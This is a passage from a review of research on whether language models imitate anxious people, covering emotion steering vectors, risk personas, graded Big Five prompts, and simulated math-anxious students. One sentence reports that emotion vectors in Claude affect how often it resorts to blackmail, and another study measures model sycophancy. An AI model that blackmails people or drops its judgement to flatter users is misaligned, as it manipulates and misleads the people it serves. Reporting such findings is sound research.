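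The model's written reasoning helps explain the extreme effect of the prompt. In one example, the larger Qwen3-8B wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, applied the common belief that fear makes people want security, and chose accordingly. People who are really frightened rarely work out what a frightened person ought to do, and may well take a gamble that is good enough. With the vector, the reasoning instead contained phrases such as "I'm shaking".

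That does not show that the vector faithfully simulates fear. In the same example, Qwen3-8B repeated itself, misread the question and began comparing which option was worse. The vector's strength was at the top of the range for that model, so some of its effect may come from disrupting the model's reasoning. But disruption alone would push choices towards an even split, whereas the fear vector shifted them towards safety.

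Results also differed between models and tasks. In Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the prompt sometimes separated the emotions more clearly than the vector did. Without step-by-step reasoning, several models barely responded to the payoffs, whatever the emotion. When Qwen3-4B had to choose between known and unknown odds, a sadness prompt increased its preference for known odds, while a sadness vector reduced it, as sadness does in people. Tak and colleagues took the human results from published work rather than giving people the same questions, so "more human-like" refers to the direction and general shape of the changes, not their size.

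### Vectors for fear and nervousness in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. The researchers made vectors for 171 emotion words, including "afraid" and "nervous". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

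A vector made by comparing fearful text with neutral text, as in Tak and colleagues' experiments, may partly represent emotional or unpleasant writing in general. Ben-Zion and colleagues' study did not resolve this problem either. Anthropic's method subtracts the other emotions, which removes whatever all the emotions share, although the vectors for fear and other unpleasant emotions could still overlap.

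The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. Claude's activity along the vector for "afraid" rose when a user described somebody breaking into their flat, though the message did not mention fear. Activity along emotion vectors also changed when the researchers altered only the dose, from safe to dangerous, in a message about taking a painkiller.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the vector for "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that were more active for preferred activities also tended to raise preference when added. The researchers report that the vectors also influence misbehaviour, including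 how often Claude resorts to blackmail. These findings show that internal representations of emotion can change what a model does, but not that the model matches anxious people, because psychologists have no data on how anxious people would rank these activities.

The study also suggests a reason Ho and colleagues' scenes had so little effect. In Claude, emotion representations reflect the emotion relevant at that point in the text. They do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how a character feels, though the model can still look back at earlier passages. If the smaller models work similarly, a scene about an unfair dismissal may matter little once the conversation is about cards and penalties. Tak and colleagues' vector could not fade this way because they kept adding it. Neither pattern quite resembles human state anxiety, which usually outlasts its cause for a while and then subsides.

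### Risk personas and a predator

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave Llama-3.3-70B personas with lasting attitudes to risk instead of emotions. None of the personas mentions anxiety, so we cannot learn from them how anxious people behave. But we can compare the model with people unusually directly, because 764 human participants had already played the same game.

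Players choose among nine locations on the way to a predator. A successful visit earns the square of the location's number, from 1 point at the safest location to 81 at the most dangerous. Players lose 10 points if they are attacked. Attacks are more likely closer to the predator, but players have to learn from experience how likely they are. They face two predators, one more dangerous than the other, for 120 rounds alone and then 60 rounds with a partner.

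The persona names are misleading. The "risky" persona leans towards the bolder option, and the "neutral" one weighs risk and safety about equally. The "averse" persona, however, believes that the best choice has the highest average payoff and intends to weigh gains and losses evenly, which describes someone indifferent to risk. Okada and colleagues chose the label because agents with this persona behaved cautiously. They had also tried two personas that plainly described avoiding risk, but all 100 agents with those personas stayed at location 1 in every round. The model applied the described tendency as a strict rule, as it did with the fear prompt.

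The results for the last 60 rounds alone were as follows.

| Group | Average location | Standard deviation | Rounds with an attack | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 1.36 | 33% | 11.4 |
| Model without a persona | 4.26 | 0.70 | 24% | 11.6 |
| "Averse" persona | 3.11 | 0.88 | 15% | 7.7 |
| "Neutral" persona | 4.45 | 0.52 | 27% | 12.1 |
| "Risky" persona | 7.18 | 0.60 | 58% | 14.7 |

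Without a persona, the model was somewhat more cautious than people on average and varied about half as much. The personas created variety mainly by placing the groups far apart. The risky and averse agents differed by 4.1 locations, a d of more than 5. No human groups received these descriptions, but if people's averages follow a bell curve, the spread of their scores implies a difference of about 3.5 locations between the boldest quarter and the most cautious quarter. A mild statement about leaning towards the bolder option therefore produced an average that relatively few people reach.

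In the second part of the game, partners chose separately and both went to the midpoint of their choices. People and agents alike moved towards their partners, but the bolder member moved further in human pairs (0.54 locations, compared with 0.34 for the more cautious member), while the more cautious member moved further in agent pairs (0.67, compared with 0.36). Part of this difference may come from the way the researchers paired the agents, whose starting positions were further apart than people's.

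Agents matched people on whether partners converged, but differed in how they moved from round to round. People adjusted more when they were further from their partner, and they responded to the partner's last move. Agents responded only about a fifth as strongly to the distance and not detectably to the last move. People also claimed more credit for successes than they accepted blame for attacks. Agents showed a much smaller gap, answering "equally both of us" in 74% of rounds. Okada and colleagues suggest that the personas may have made the agents too predictable for the usual back-and-forth to develop.

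### Worry and everyday purchases

People's behaviour is less uniform than these prompts imply. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) cites one experiment in which financial professionals became more cautious after being made fearful, and another in which fearful participants took more risks. In the paper's own study, which concerns a different kind of decision, stress and worry were associated with better choices.

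They analysed the 2015 purchases of 1,664 Danish households, recorded by barcode. They judged the quality of the decisions by looking for contradictions, which avoided judging anybody's tastes. For example, no stable set of preferences explains why a shopper would buy basket X on Monday when basket Y would have cost less, then buy Y on Tuesday when X would have cost less. They measured these contradictions with an efficiency index, on which 1 means no contradictions and 0.9 is equivalent to wasting a tenth of the budget. The households' average score was 0.51.

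Households whose main shopper reported more stress and anxiety had a slightly higher index, as did those with more financial concerns. After the researchers accounted for age, income and other circumstances, a one-point increase in either score was associated with an index 0.017 higher. Crawford and Pless suggest that worried people pay closer attention to prices in an area of life they can control. In contrast, a study they cite found that relieving manufacturing workers' financial worries raised productivity, apparently because worry had been distracting them.

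The Danish result is a weak benchmark for a model. Adding all seven psychological scores to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 9.2% to 10.2%. The households filled in the survey in November, after making most of the purchases. The stress score combines nervousness with feeling overwhelmed. About 98% of the prices needed for the calculation were missing, because no household buys every product every day, so the researchers filled each gap with a price drawn at random from those recorded for the same product. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an anxious persona should do worse at everything.

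Tak and colleagues made a related measurement in models, testing how consistently their choices followed the basic rules of rational preference. Inducing an emotion by either method made the models slightly less consistent, whereas the more worried Danish shoppers were slightly more consistent. These results do not directly conflict, because the figure for the models averages over anger, joy, sadness and fear, and a briefly induced emotion differs from everyday worry. A closer test would give worried and calm personas the baskets and prices that the Danish households faced and calculate the same index.

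## Trait levels written into a prompt

The fear prompt and the risk personas in the gambling studies each described one fixed attitude. People's anxiety varies in degree, so researchers who want to simulate respondents with low, moderate and high anxiety have to describe the degree in the prompt. Models follow these descriptions closely when they fill in a questionnaire but much less reliably in other tasks, and the evidence for anxiety in particular is limited.

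Most of this research uses the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency towards unpleasant emotions, is the closest of the five to trait anxiety, but it also includes other components such as anger and low mood. A prompt that raises neuroticism may therefore produce answers that are as irritable or gloomy as they are anxious.

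### Adjectives in nine grades

The best-known method comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in 2025. The researchers started from an established list of 70 adjectives that mark the low and high ends of the Big Five traits. A specialist in psychological testing filled gaps in the list, bringing it to 104. The markers for neuroticism include "easygoing" and "anxious", and "emotionally stable" and "emotionally unstable".

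Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" turn each pair into a scale with nine levels. For anxiety, it runs roughly from extremely easygoing, through a neutral midpoint, to extremely anxious. The researchers also gave each simulated respondent one of 50 short biographies with details such as a liking for remodelling homes. A prompt for very low neuroticism might look like this (the wording is an illustration, and a real prompt would contain more adjectives):

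> Respond in a way that fits this description: I like to remodel homes. I am extremely easygoing and extremely emotionally stable. How accurately does the statement "I worry a lot" describe you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate)?

For very high neuroticism, only the second sentence of the description would change, to "I am extremely anxious and extremely emotionally unstable." The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the five options and took the most probable one, instead of letting the model write an answer. Each questionnaire item went into a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

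Serapio-García and colleagues used each of twelve models to simulate 2,250 respondents. Each respondent's prompt combined one of 50 biographies with one of five traits at one of nine levels. The respondents then answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. In eleven of the models, the average rank correlation between the requested trait level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. A rank correlation measures only how well the order of the scores matches the order of the requested levels.

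The models differed more in how far their scores moved. Between the lowest and highest prompted levels, Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model, moved an average of 3.67 points across the five traits, out of a possible 4 on the 1-to-5 scale. The much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct moved 0.78. Prompting for one trait also shifted scores on the others somewhat, with neuroticism and conscientiousness shifting the most.

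The prompts had less effect on scores when the researchers set all five traits at once, which is closer to describing a whole person. In the small Flan-PaLM 8B, the agreeableness score rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest when the prompt described agreeableness alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it described all five traits. In the best models, each trait's score still changed by at least 2.5 points on average.

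None of this shows which people the nine levels correspond to. A model that is told it is "very anxious" and then scores 4.6 out of 5 has followed the instruction, but if hardly anybody in the population scores that high, a group of such respondents is more anxious than most anxious people. Respondents at the same level differ only in their biographies, which describe hobbies, food and family and have little to do with neuroticism.

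### Anxiety descriptions and questionnaire answers

Other researchers describe the trait in full sentences. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) adapted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of 567 true-or-false statements that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. They wrote three descriptions for each of 15 MMPI scales, including one for anxiety, and added each description to 100 short biographies.

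The weak anxiety description begins "I am often anxious, moody and unsure of myself" and then mentions fear of failure, modesty, a sense of responsibility and double-checking. The strong one begins "I am very anxious, moody and insecure" and adds low self-esteem, distress about being ugly, a feeling of being different and a possible inferiority complex. The descriptions differ in content as well as degree, so if a model scores higher after the strong one, we can't tell whether it responded to the stronger wording or to the added details.

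The third description should be the opposite of anxiety, but it describes someone self-centred and cynical who lacks empathy and will "often behave rudely and harshly", rather than someone calm. The opposite description for depression describes a cheerful optimist. Vasiliuk and colleagues had another language model rank the descriptions to check their order, but a psychologist would probably have spotted the problem with the anxiety set.

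This flaw affects the results, because the researchers summarised each model's response to the descriptions as an average of three differences:

shift = average of (baseline − opposite), (weak − baseline) and (strong − baseline)

A third of the anxiety shift thus depends on how anxious the model appears when told to be rude. The anxiety shift was 0.42 in the most responsive model, Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, 0.25 in Llama-3.1 70B Instruct and about zero in Falcon 7B Instruct. It was smaller than the depression shift in all 29 models in the published table (the depression shift was 0.60, 0.47 and 0.15 in the same three models). A likely reason is that rudeness is a poor opposite of anxiety, although the strong depression description also contains an unusually long list of symptoms.

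Vasiliuk and colleagues found that large, instruction-tuned models almost always changed their scores in the intended direction, in 98% to 100% of cases for the strong descriptions. They did not compare the size of the change with data from people. They standardised the scores against 41 language models, so a score of 50 means average for a model. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large a change would be appropriate, and that an overreaction may indicate instability.

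Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, told GPT-4 to chat like either an anxious or a non-anxious person. Each prompt included answers to the 20 items of a STAI scale, such as "I almost always feel nervous and restless" for the anxious version. Participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, chatted with each version for up to ten minutes and rated how similar, close and understood they felt.

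The 89 people in the analysis generally preferred the non-anxious version. On a scale from −2 to +2, their average affinity was 0.61 for the non-anxious version and −0.20 for the anxious one. But more anxious participants felt closer to the anxious version (a rank correlation of 0.30), and there was no such link for the non-anxious version. The published correlation between anxiety and the difference in affinity between the two versions is 0.22, but its published p-value, 0.009, would fit a correlation of about 0.27.

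This is one of the few studies in which anxious people reacted to a model's imitation of anxiety, and their ratings suggest that they recognised something in it, though it may have been fairly crude. The anxious version's most distinctive words included "worry", "anxious" and "nervous", while the non-anxious version's included "awesome" and "absolutely", which suggest enthusiasm more than calm. Castiello and colleagues did not test whether the model said what an anxious person would have said. They could have done so by having anxious and calm participants answer the messages GPT-4 received and comparing the replies.

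A later experiment in the same paper has a similar problem. 100 people talked to one model that imitated their own Big Five profile and another that imitated the reverse, and 64% felt closer to the first. But the first model also wrote noticeably more positive messages, so people may have been responding partly to its positive tone.

### Why a high correlation proves little

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between requested and measured neuroticism, even higher than in the earlier research and the highest of the Big Five traits. Bin Tareaf simulated online communities of 100 agents that discussed political topics, and described each agent's traits with nine graded levels. The agents completed a 120-item Big Five questionnaire before the discussions.

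This correlation links an instruction to be anxious with answers to questions about being anxious, so its size is less surprising than it would be if it linked two separate observations of a person. A model needs only to connect "extremely anxious" with a statement about worry and "extremely" with the top of the scale. It could do so by knowing English, without knowing how anxious people differ from calm ones. The prompts that Castiello and colleagues used would make the task even easier, because a model that then took the STAI would already have the answers in its instructions.

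Differences between models fit this explanation. Serapio-García and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to do what users ask, with their base models. They gave both a second, shorter Big Five questionnaire and checked whether the scores agreed with those from the first. In Google's 62-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.05 before instruction tuning and 0.87 after. The researchers suggest that the abilities that help a model follow instructions and understand language also help it imitate personality. Consistent questionnaire scores may therefore show mainly that a model is good at following a description.

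Using a questionnaire with different wording helps only a little. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) gave personas set levels of the Big Five traits and had them answer questionnaires about anxiety and depression. Assigned neuroticism was a dominant predictor of both scores. A description of a neurotic persona shares fewer words with an anxiety questionnaire than a description of an anxious persona does, but the ideas are still so close that a model could connect them without knowing anything about anxious people in particular. Many MMPI statements have a less obvious purpose, including one about enjoying scientific literature. However, Vasiliuk and colleagues used the MMPI's content scales, which group statements by subject, so many of the anxiety statements presumably concern worry and tension.

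A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Bin Tareaf found a model that put nine levels of agreeableness in almost perfect order, with a correlation of 0.96, although its scores for the lowest and highest levels were only 0.71 points apart on a five-point scale. Its behaviour in the simulated community hardly changed with the trait either. After seeing this case, Bin Tareaf added a rule, applied to every model, that excluded any whose scores moved by less than one point. The nine levels also make a high correlation easier to achieve because they range from one extreme to the other, while most people are somewhere in the middle. Telling a slightly anxious person from one of average anxiety is harder than telling "extremely anxious" from "extremely easygoing".

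Checking questionnaires against other questionnaires is a weak test, so Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts in character. A program that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Its neuroticism ratings had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.77 with the requested level. Flan-PaLM's frequent words included "nervous", "stressed", "depressed" and "hate" at the highest level of neuroticism, and "happy" and "relaxing" at the lowest.

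The posts are a better test than a second questionnaire, but they still test only language. A model could follow the prompt and be rated as anxious by the program just by using the vocabulary of anxiety. Across all five traits, the average correlation between questionnaire scores and the personality expressed in the posts was 0.67 in the models, compared with 0.38 in earlier human research. A model standing in for people should match the human figure, so the higher correlation is an error, although the researchers count it as a success because it exceeds that figure. An anxious person also posts about football and birthdays, and may hide the anxiety altogether, whereas a model whose instructions consist mostly of synonyms for "anxious" has little else to express.

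The evidence would be more convincing if a model reproduced a human finding that cannot be inferred from the wording of the prompt. Fan and colleagues, for example, found less directed exploration in people with more bodily anxiety but not in people who worried more. To reproduce this, a model given a persona of each kind would have to show a difference that most writers probably could not guess.

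### Self-reports and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models behave as their questionnaire answers suggest. They gave twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then measured behaviour with tasks adapted from psychology:

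- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- For social bias, it matched words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of two social groups.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions, some about invented things, and rated its confidence twice. The researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy, and its first rating with its second.
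- For sycophancy, it judged a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

Studies of people gave an expected direction for most combinations of trait and task. About 24% of the associations in the models were statistically significant, more than chance alone would produce. Only 52% of those ran in the expected direction, when chance would give 50%. When the researchers counted all associations, significant or not, neuroticism matched the expected direction least often of any trait, at 45%, though the margin of error easily included 50%.

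Han and colleagues gave the models no traits in this part of the study, so these figures do not show how an anxious persona behaves. The scores varied only because of differences between three general-purpose system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. This is a little like questioning one person 27 times and asking whether small changes in their answers predict how many cards they turn over. With so little variation in the trait, even a real link would be hard to detect. The result does undermine the practice of predicting a model's behaviour from its score on a personality test.

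The largest models did somewhat better. Associations went in the same direction as in people 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% of the time for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, though only the Qwen3-235B result was reliably above chance. Both models are now old, and the researchers left out models that reason step by step before answering, so current models may show a closer link.

In the second part of the study, Han and colleagues used persona prompts to make the models either agreeable or high in self-regulation. They measured sycophancy for the agreeable persona and risk-taking for the self-regulated one. They wrote each persona in three ways, one of them based on the graded adjectives, and then tested whether a model's answers predicted that it had been given a persona. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a persona being present changed with each standard deviation increase in the measure,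 converted from the published coefficients. A value of 1 means that the measure did not help predict whether a persona was present.

| Persona | Odds multiplied by, for the matching self-report | Odds multiplied by, for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 37 to 81 | 0.95 to 1.4 (sycophancy) |
| High self-regulation | 9 to 18 | 0.87 to 1.2 (risk-taking) |

The persona showed clearly in the self-reports but barely in the behaviour. The only partial exception was sycophancy, which had a weak but significant link to the persona with at least one wording of the prompt. But even the self-reports did not match the persona exactly. The self-regulation persona raised conscientiousness more than self-regulation itself, and it lowered agreeableness and openness, although all four traits had risen together in the first part of the study.

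Persona prompts can change a model's behaviour substantially. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, a fear prompt nearly stopped a model from gambling, and in Okada and colleagues' game, a sentence about leaning towards the bolder option moved agents much closer to the predator. Han and colleagues' conclusion that persona prompts change what a model says about itself but leave its behaviour largely alone is therefore too general. The effect may depend on how obvious the connection is between the description and the choice. Most people expect frightened people to play safe, but it is much less obvious how many cards a person with good self-regulation should turn over, or whether an agreeable person should give up a moral judgement because somebody disagrees. A model that works out its choice from the description would change its behaviour a lot when the connection is obvious and very little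 when it isn't.

Neuroticism prompts have affected at least one kind of behaviour besides questionnaires and posts. In Bin Tareaf's simulated communities, agents privately reported their opinions on issues such as gun control. Communities with high average neuroticism moved further from neutral than ordinary ones, and in one run the agents split into two camps of almost equal size. Their answers on a neutral, non-political topic did not become more varied in the same way, so the effect was probably not just due to words such as "extremely" prompting extreme answers. But nobody has tested whether communities of highly neurotic people divide like this, and the opinions were again ratings on a scale.

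*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts can also alter performance on tests of ability and safety. The studies do not support a simple rule that prompts change only what a model says. They show that a researcher cannot take a high neuroticism score as evidence that a persona will act anxiously, and has to measure the behaviour itself.

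### Setting the trait inside the model

The main evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. Like Tak and colleagues with their emotion vectors, they changed a model's internal activity instead of giving it a persona prompt. They increased the activity of some neurons (individual units in the network) and suppressed others, choosing neurons whose activity differs between examples of high and low levels of a Big Five trait.

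The researchers gave the altered models six standard tests covering reasoning, mathematics, expert knowledge and following detailed instructions, then compared the results for high and low settings of each trait.

Chen and colleagues predicted from human research that high openness and conscientiousness would help performance and that high neuroticism would harm it, because anxious thoughts take up working memory. They report that 14 of 19 comparisons (74%) went in the predicted direction. This appears to contradict the near-chance result in *The Personality Illusion*.

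The count of 14 successes in 19 comparisons is hard to reconcile with the result for neuroticism. The paper reports a success rate of 87.5% for both openness and conscientiousness, and describes the openness rate as seven of eight benchmarks. If both rates mean seven of eight, these two traits account for all 14 successes, which leaves none for the other three comparisons. Yet the paper also reports 57.1% consistency for neuroticism, which would be impossible with no successes. It is also unclear how there could be eight benchmarks when the researchers used six. They do not list the 19 comparisons, so readers cannot resolve the contradiction.

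Their table of results by trait is more informative.

| Trait | Average accuracy, high minus low setting (percentage points) | Average size of the gap, ignoring direction | Results in the same direction as the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.17 | 11.96 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.42 | 11.70 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 | 8.06 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 | 6.31 | 88.1% |
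| Neuroticism | −1.86 | 4.00 | 57.1% |

Neuroticism had the smallest and least consistent effect. On average, models were slightly less accurate at the high setting, as expected. All five percentages in the last column fit a total of 42 results, such as seven models on six tests. If that is the total, high neuroticism lowered accuracy in 24 cases and did not in 18, which is close to an even split. The measure also tends to overstate consistency, because it counts how many results agree with their own average, and more than half usually will. The 57.1% that the paper reports as neuroticism's agreement with people appears to be this same agreement with the average.

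Chen and colleagues also say that models prompted to have low neuroticism consistently did better on tests that need sustained attention, as research on anxiety would predict, but their table does not break down the results in a way that lets readers check this.

Every setting of every trait made the models worse at a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion reduced their accuracy by an average of 39.5 percentage points, from about 62%. Introversion does not impair people's reasoning nearly this much, so in this case the intervention seems to have damaged the models. Some of the differences between high and low settings may only reflect which setting did more damage. The effects on reasoning also nearly disappeared in the largest model the researchers tested, which had 14 billion parameters and was still small by current standards.

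*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports more specific effects of strengthening or weakening a single internal feature associated with neuroticism. On a test of social abilities, a model's score for rule-following was 0.61 with the feature weakened, 0.56 with no change and 0.46 with it strengthened. Scores for managing anger, organisation and consistency also fell as the feature grew stronger. This resembles the poorer self-control that psychologists associate with high neuroticism. But creative skill rose from 0.48 to 0.72 and social warmth from 0.47 to 0.56, and neither increase is usually associated with high neuroticism.

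These scores probably come from a small number of questions. The rule-following scores are consistent with a test of 56 or 57 questions, in which case the whole drop is about nine answers. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) lists the same three rule-following scores for the same feature, so it does not independently confirm them.

*The Personality Illusion* and the neuron experiments mostly measure different things. Han and colleagues tested whether a model's self-description predicts its behavior in tasks that mainly concern attitudes and preferences. Chen and colleagues tested whether changing the network alters its accuracy on problems with right answers, and did not use the model's self-description to predict anything. Both findings could be correct, since an intervention can change performance in a model whose questionnaire scores predict nothing. The persona experiments do not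 overlap either, because Han and colleagues changed agreeableness and self-regulation with prompts, while Chen and colleagues changed the Big Five through neurons.

The two papers' results for neuroticism are more alike than their headline figures suggest. One found that neuroticism was linked to behaviour in the same direction as in people 45% of the time, and the other found a small average effect whose direction was consistent in 57% of cases. Neither had people do the same tasks, and neither told a model it was anxious and then measured its behaviour. Research on simulated students comes closer to that test, because the persona has a particular kind of anxiety and does the kind of task that provokes it.

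## Simulated students with high and low math anxiety

Math anxiety is tension and worry about situations that involve numbers, from sitting an exam to splitting a bill. It affects roughly 20% of students in nearly every education system studied, according to *Network psychometrics and cognitive network science open new ways* (Stella, 2021). It correlates only weakly with academic performance, so a model could not convincingly imitate a math-anxious student just by getting sums wrong.

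A research group at the University of Trento in Italy, which includes Stella, has made the main comparisons between real and simulated students. Its studies have an advantage over most of the experiments described so far, because people and models completed the same tasks. Their serious drawback is that the researchers never told the models how anxious to be. Instead, each simulated student filled in an anxiety questionnaire, and the researchers then sorted the students into high and low scorers.

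### From word associations to a network

In *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025) tested two samples of psychology students and had GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4o simulate 300 students each. The researchers removed people who had left too many answers blank or had given no associations for "math" and "anxiety", which reduced the human samples from 75 to 70 and from 80 to 57. People with math anxiety often avoid the subject, so some of those removed may have been among the most anxious.

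The first task was the Italian version of the Math Anxiety Scale. Students rate from 1 to 5 how anxious each of 23 situations makes them, so totals run from 23 to 115. Nine of the situations involve evaluation, such as a surprise test. Eight come from everyday life, such as working out the change in a shop, and six involve only watching or listening, such as seeing a teacher write equations on the board.

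Students then saw about 40 cue words, including "exam", "mathematics" and "curiosity", and wrote the first three words each one brought to mind. Finally, they rated every cue and every response from very negative to very positive.

The researchers turned each student's associations into a network by linking every cue to its responses. Suppose a student gave these answers (the example is invented):

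| Cue | Responses |
|---|---|
| anxiety | exam, fear, heart |
| exam | anxiety, grade, study |
| statistics | anxiety, numbers, boredom |
| science | discovery, future, laboratory |

In this network, "anxiety" has links to "exam", "fear", "heart" and "statistics". The link to "exam" counts once, although the student gave each word as a response to the other. A word's degree is its number of links, so the degree of "anxiety" is 4. If the student had also answered "anxiety" to the cues "professor" and "test", its degree would be 6. A student can give at most three responses to "anxiety" itself, so a high degree means that many other cues made the student think of anxiety.

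This measure is less direct than a questionnaire, because nobody asks the students how they feel. But a student who answers "anxiety" to "exam", "statistics" and "professor" still makes their feelings fairly obvious.

### How well the networks predicted anxiety scores

In people, the degree of "anxiety" rose clearly with math anxiety. In the simulated students, the link was weak or absent.

| Group | Students | Total math anxiety, mean (standard deviation) | Degree of "anxiety", mean (standard deviation) | Correlation between the two |
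|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human sample | 70 | 48.8 (13.2) | 6.3 (1.9) | 0.42 |
| Second human sample | 57 | 51.8 (16.8) | 7.2 (2.9) | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 300 | 74.4 (5.5) | 5.5 (0.6) | Not significant |
| GPT-4o | 300 | 62.2 (8.9) | 5.6 (0.5) | 0.13 |

The first human sample is the better comparison because it received the same cue words as the models. The simulated students varied less than people do, and they were also much more anxious on average. Three quarters of GPT-3.5's students scored 71 or more, while three quarters of the people in the first sample scored below 57.

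Ciringione and colleagues then tried to predict each student's score from several features of the network at once:

predicted anxiety = a + b₁ × (degree of "anxiety") + b₂ × (rating of "anxiety") + b₃ × (rating of "math")

They added the degree of "math" as a fourth feature where it improved the fit. The table shows the percentage of the variance in scores that the features explained. At 0%, the predictions are no better than guessing the average score every time.

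| Type of math anxiety | First human sample | Second human sample | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 23.8% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Evaluation | 19.9% | 40.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Everyday and social | 19.2% | 27.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Passive observation | 18.5% | 13.1% | 1.7% | 15.4% |

The human figures are somewhat too high, because a formula with three or four features always fits a small sample partly by chance. Features unrelated to anxiety would explain around 5% of the variance in samples this small, and about 1% in a sample of 300. The gap between humans and models remains large after the usual correction, which lowers the human figures for total anxiety to about 19% and 31%, and the models' to about 1% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for GPT-4o.

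The division into three types is less well supported than the total score. *A Network Psychometric Analysis of Math Anxiety Factors in Italian Psychology Students* (Franchino, Ciringione and colleagues, 2025) tested the Italian questionnaire and found that the original three-part structure did not fit. Only the passive observation items formed a reliable group, and GPT-4o did best on that part.

### GPT-4o's partial match

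GPT-4o's result for passive observation, 15.4%, is higher than that of the second human sample, but different features produced it. In people, the degree of "anxiety" predicted this kind of math anxiety in both samples. In GPT-4o, nearly all of the 15.4% came from the rating of "math". Simulated students who rated the word lower tended to report more anxiety about watching other people do math (a correlation of −0.38).

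That link is easy to guess, but people hardly showed it. In the first human sample, no kind of math anxiety correlated significantly with the rating of "math". In the second, students who disliked the word more tended to have more everyday math anxiety (a correlation of −0.32), and the rating helped to predict evaluation anxiety. Most of these psychology students seem to have disliked math whether or not it made them anxious, so the rating was a poor indicator of who was anxious.

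GPT-4o's more anxious students linked "anxiety" to slightly more words (a higher degree), as more anxious people do. The correlation of 0.13 was statistically significant, but with 300 simulated students even a very weak correlation can be. This one accounts for less than 2% of the variance in scores, compared with 18% and 34% in people.

With GPT-3.5, by contrast, more anxious simulated students linked "math" to fewer words (a correlation of −0.15), and their math anxiety was unrelated to the number of words they linked to "anxiety". Ciringione and colleagues suggest that having fewer links to "math" resembles avoidance, but this number barely varied among GPT-3.5's students, so a few unusual networks could have produced the correlation. Neither human sample showed a significant relationship between total math anxiety and the number of words linked to "math".

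### How high and low scorers framed "math" and "anxiety"

The researchers also merged the individual networks into group networks. They split each population at its median score and left out anyone exactly on the median, leaving 33 people in each human group and 133 to 149 simulated students in each simulated group. They called a word negative if the group rated it significantly lower than its other words.

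| Group | "Math", low scorers | "Math", high scorers | "Anxiety", both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| GPT-3.5 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| GPT-4o | Positive | Negative | Negative |

GPT-4o's simulated students fit the common idea of math anxiety better than the real students did. The simulated students with high math anxiety disliked math and those with low math anxiety liked it, whereas the real students disliked it in both groups. A researcher who looked only at the simulated students would conclude that a dislike of math distinguishes anxious students from calmer ones, which was not true of the real students in this study.

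The labels "high" and "low" also cover different scores for people and models. At least half of GPT-4o's low scorers had totals of 56 or more, well above the human average of 49. Many would have been in the high group if the researchers had split them at the human median. The comparison between GPT-4o's two groups is therefore mostly between fairly anxious and very anxious students by human standards.

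People with high math anxiety associated the word "anxiety" with evaluation ("exams", "test") and with feelings such as panic and embarrassment. They linked it to 31 negative words, compared with 21 for people with low math anxiety. The students simulated by GPT-3.5 mostly named symptoms, such as tension and nervousness. GPT-4o came closer to the human responses, because its simulated students mentioned tests and exams, and those with high math anxiety also mentioned mathematics.

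GPT-3.5's positive attitude to math is surprising given an earlier study from the same line of research. Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a similar association task and found that the models tended to connect math with negative concepts. GPT-4 did so less often than the older models and 159 high-school students did. The student personas or the different procedure in the later study may explain the difference in GPT-3.5's attitude. Either way, a model's attitude to math does not seem stable enough to treat as a fixed property.

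### What was missing from the prompt

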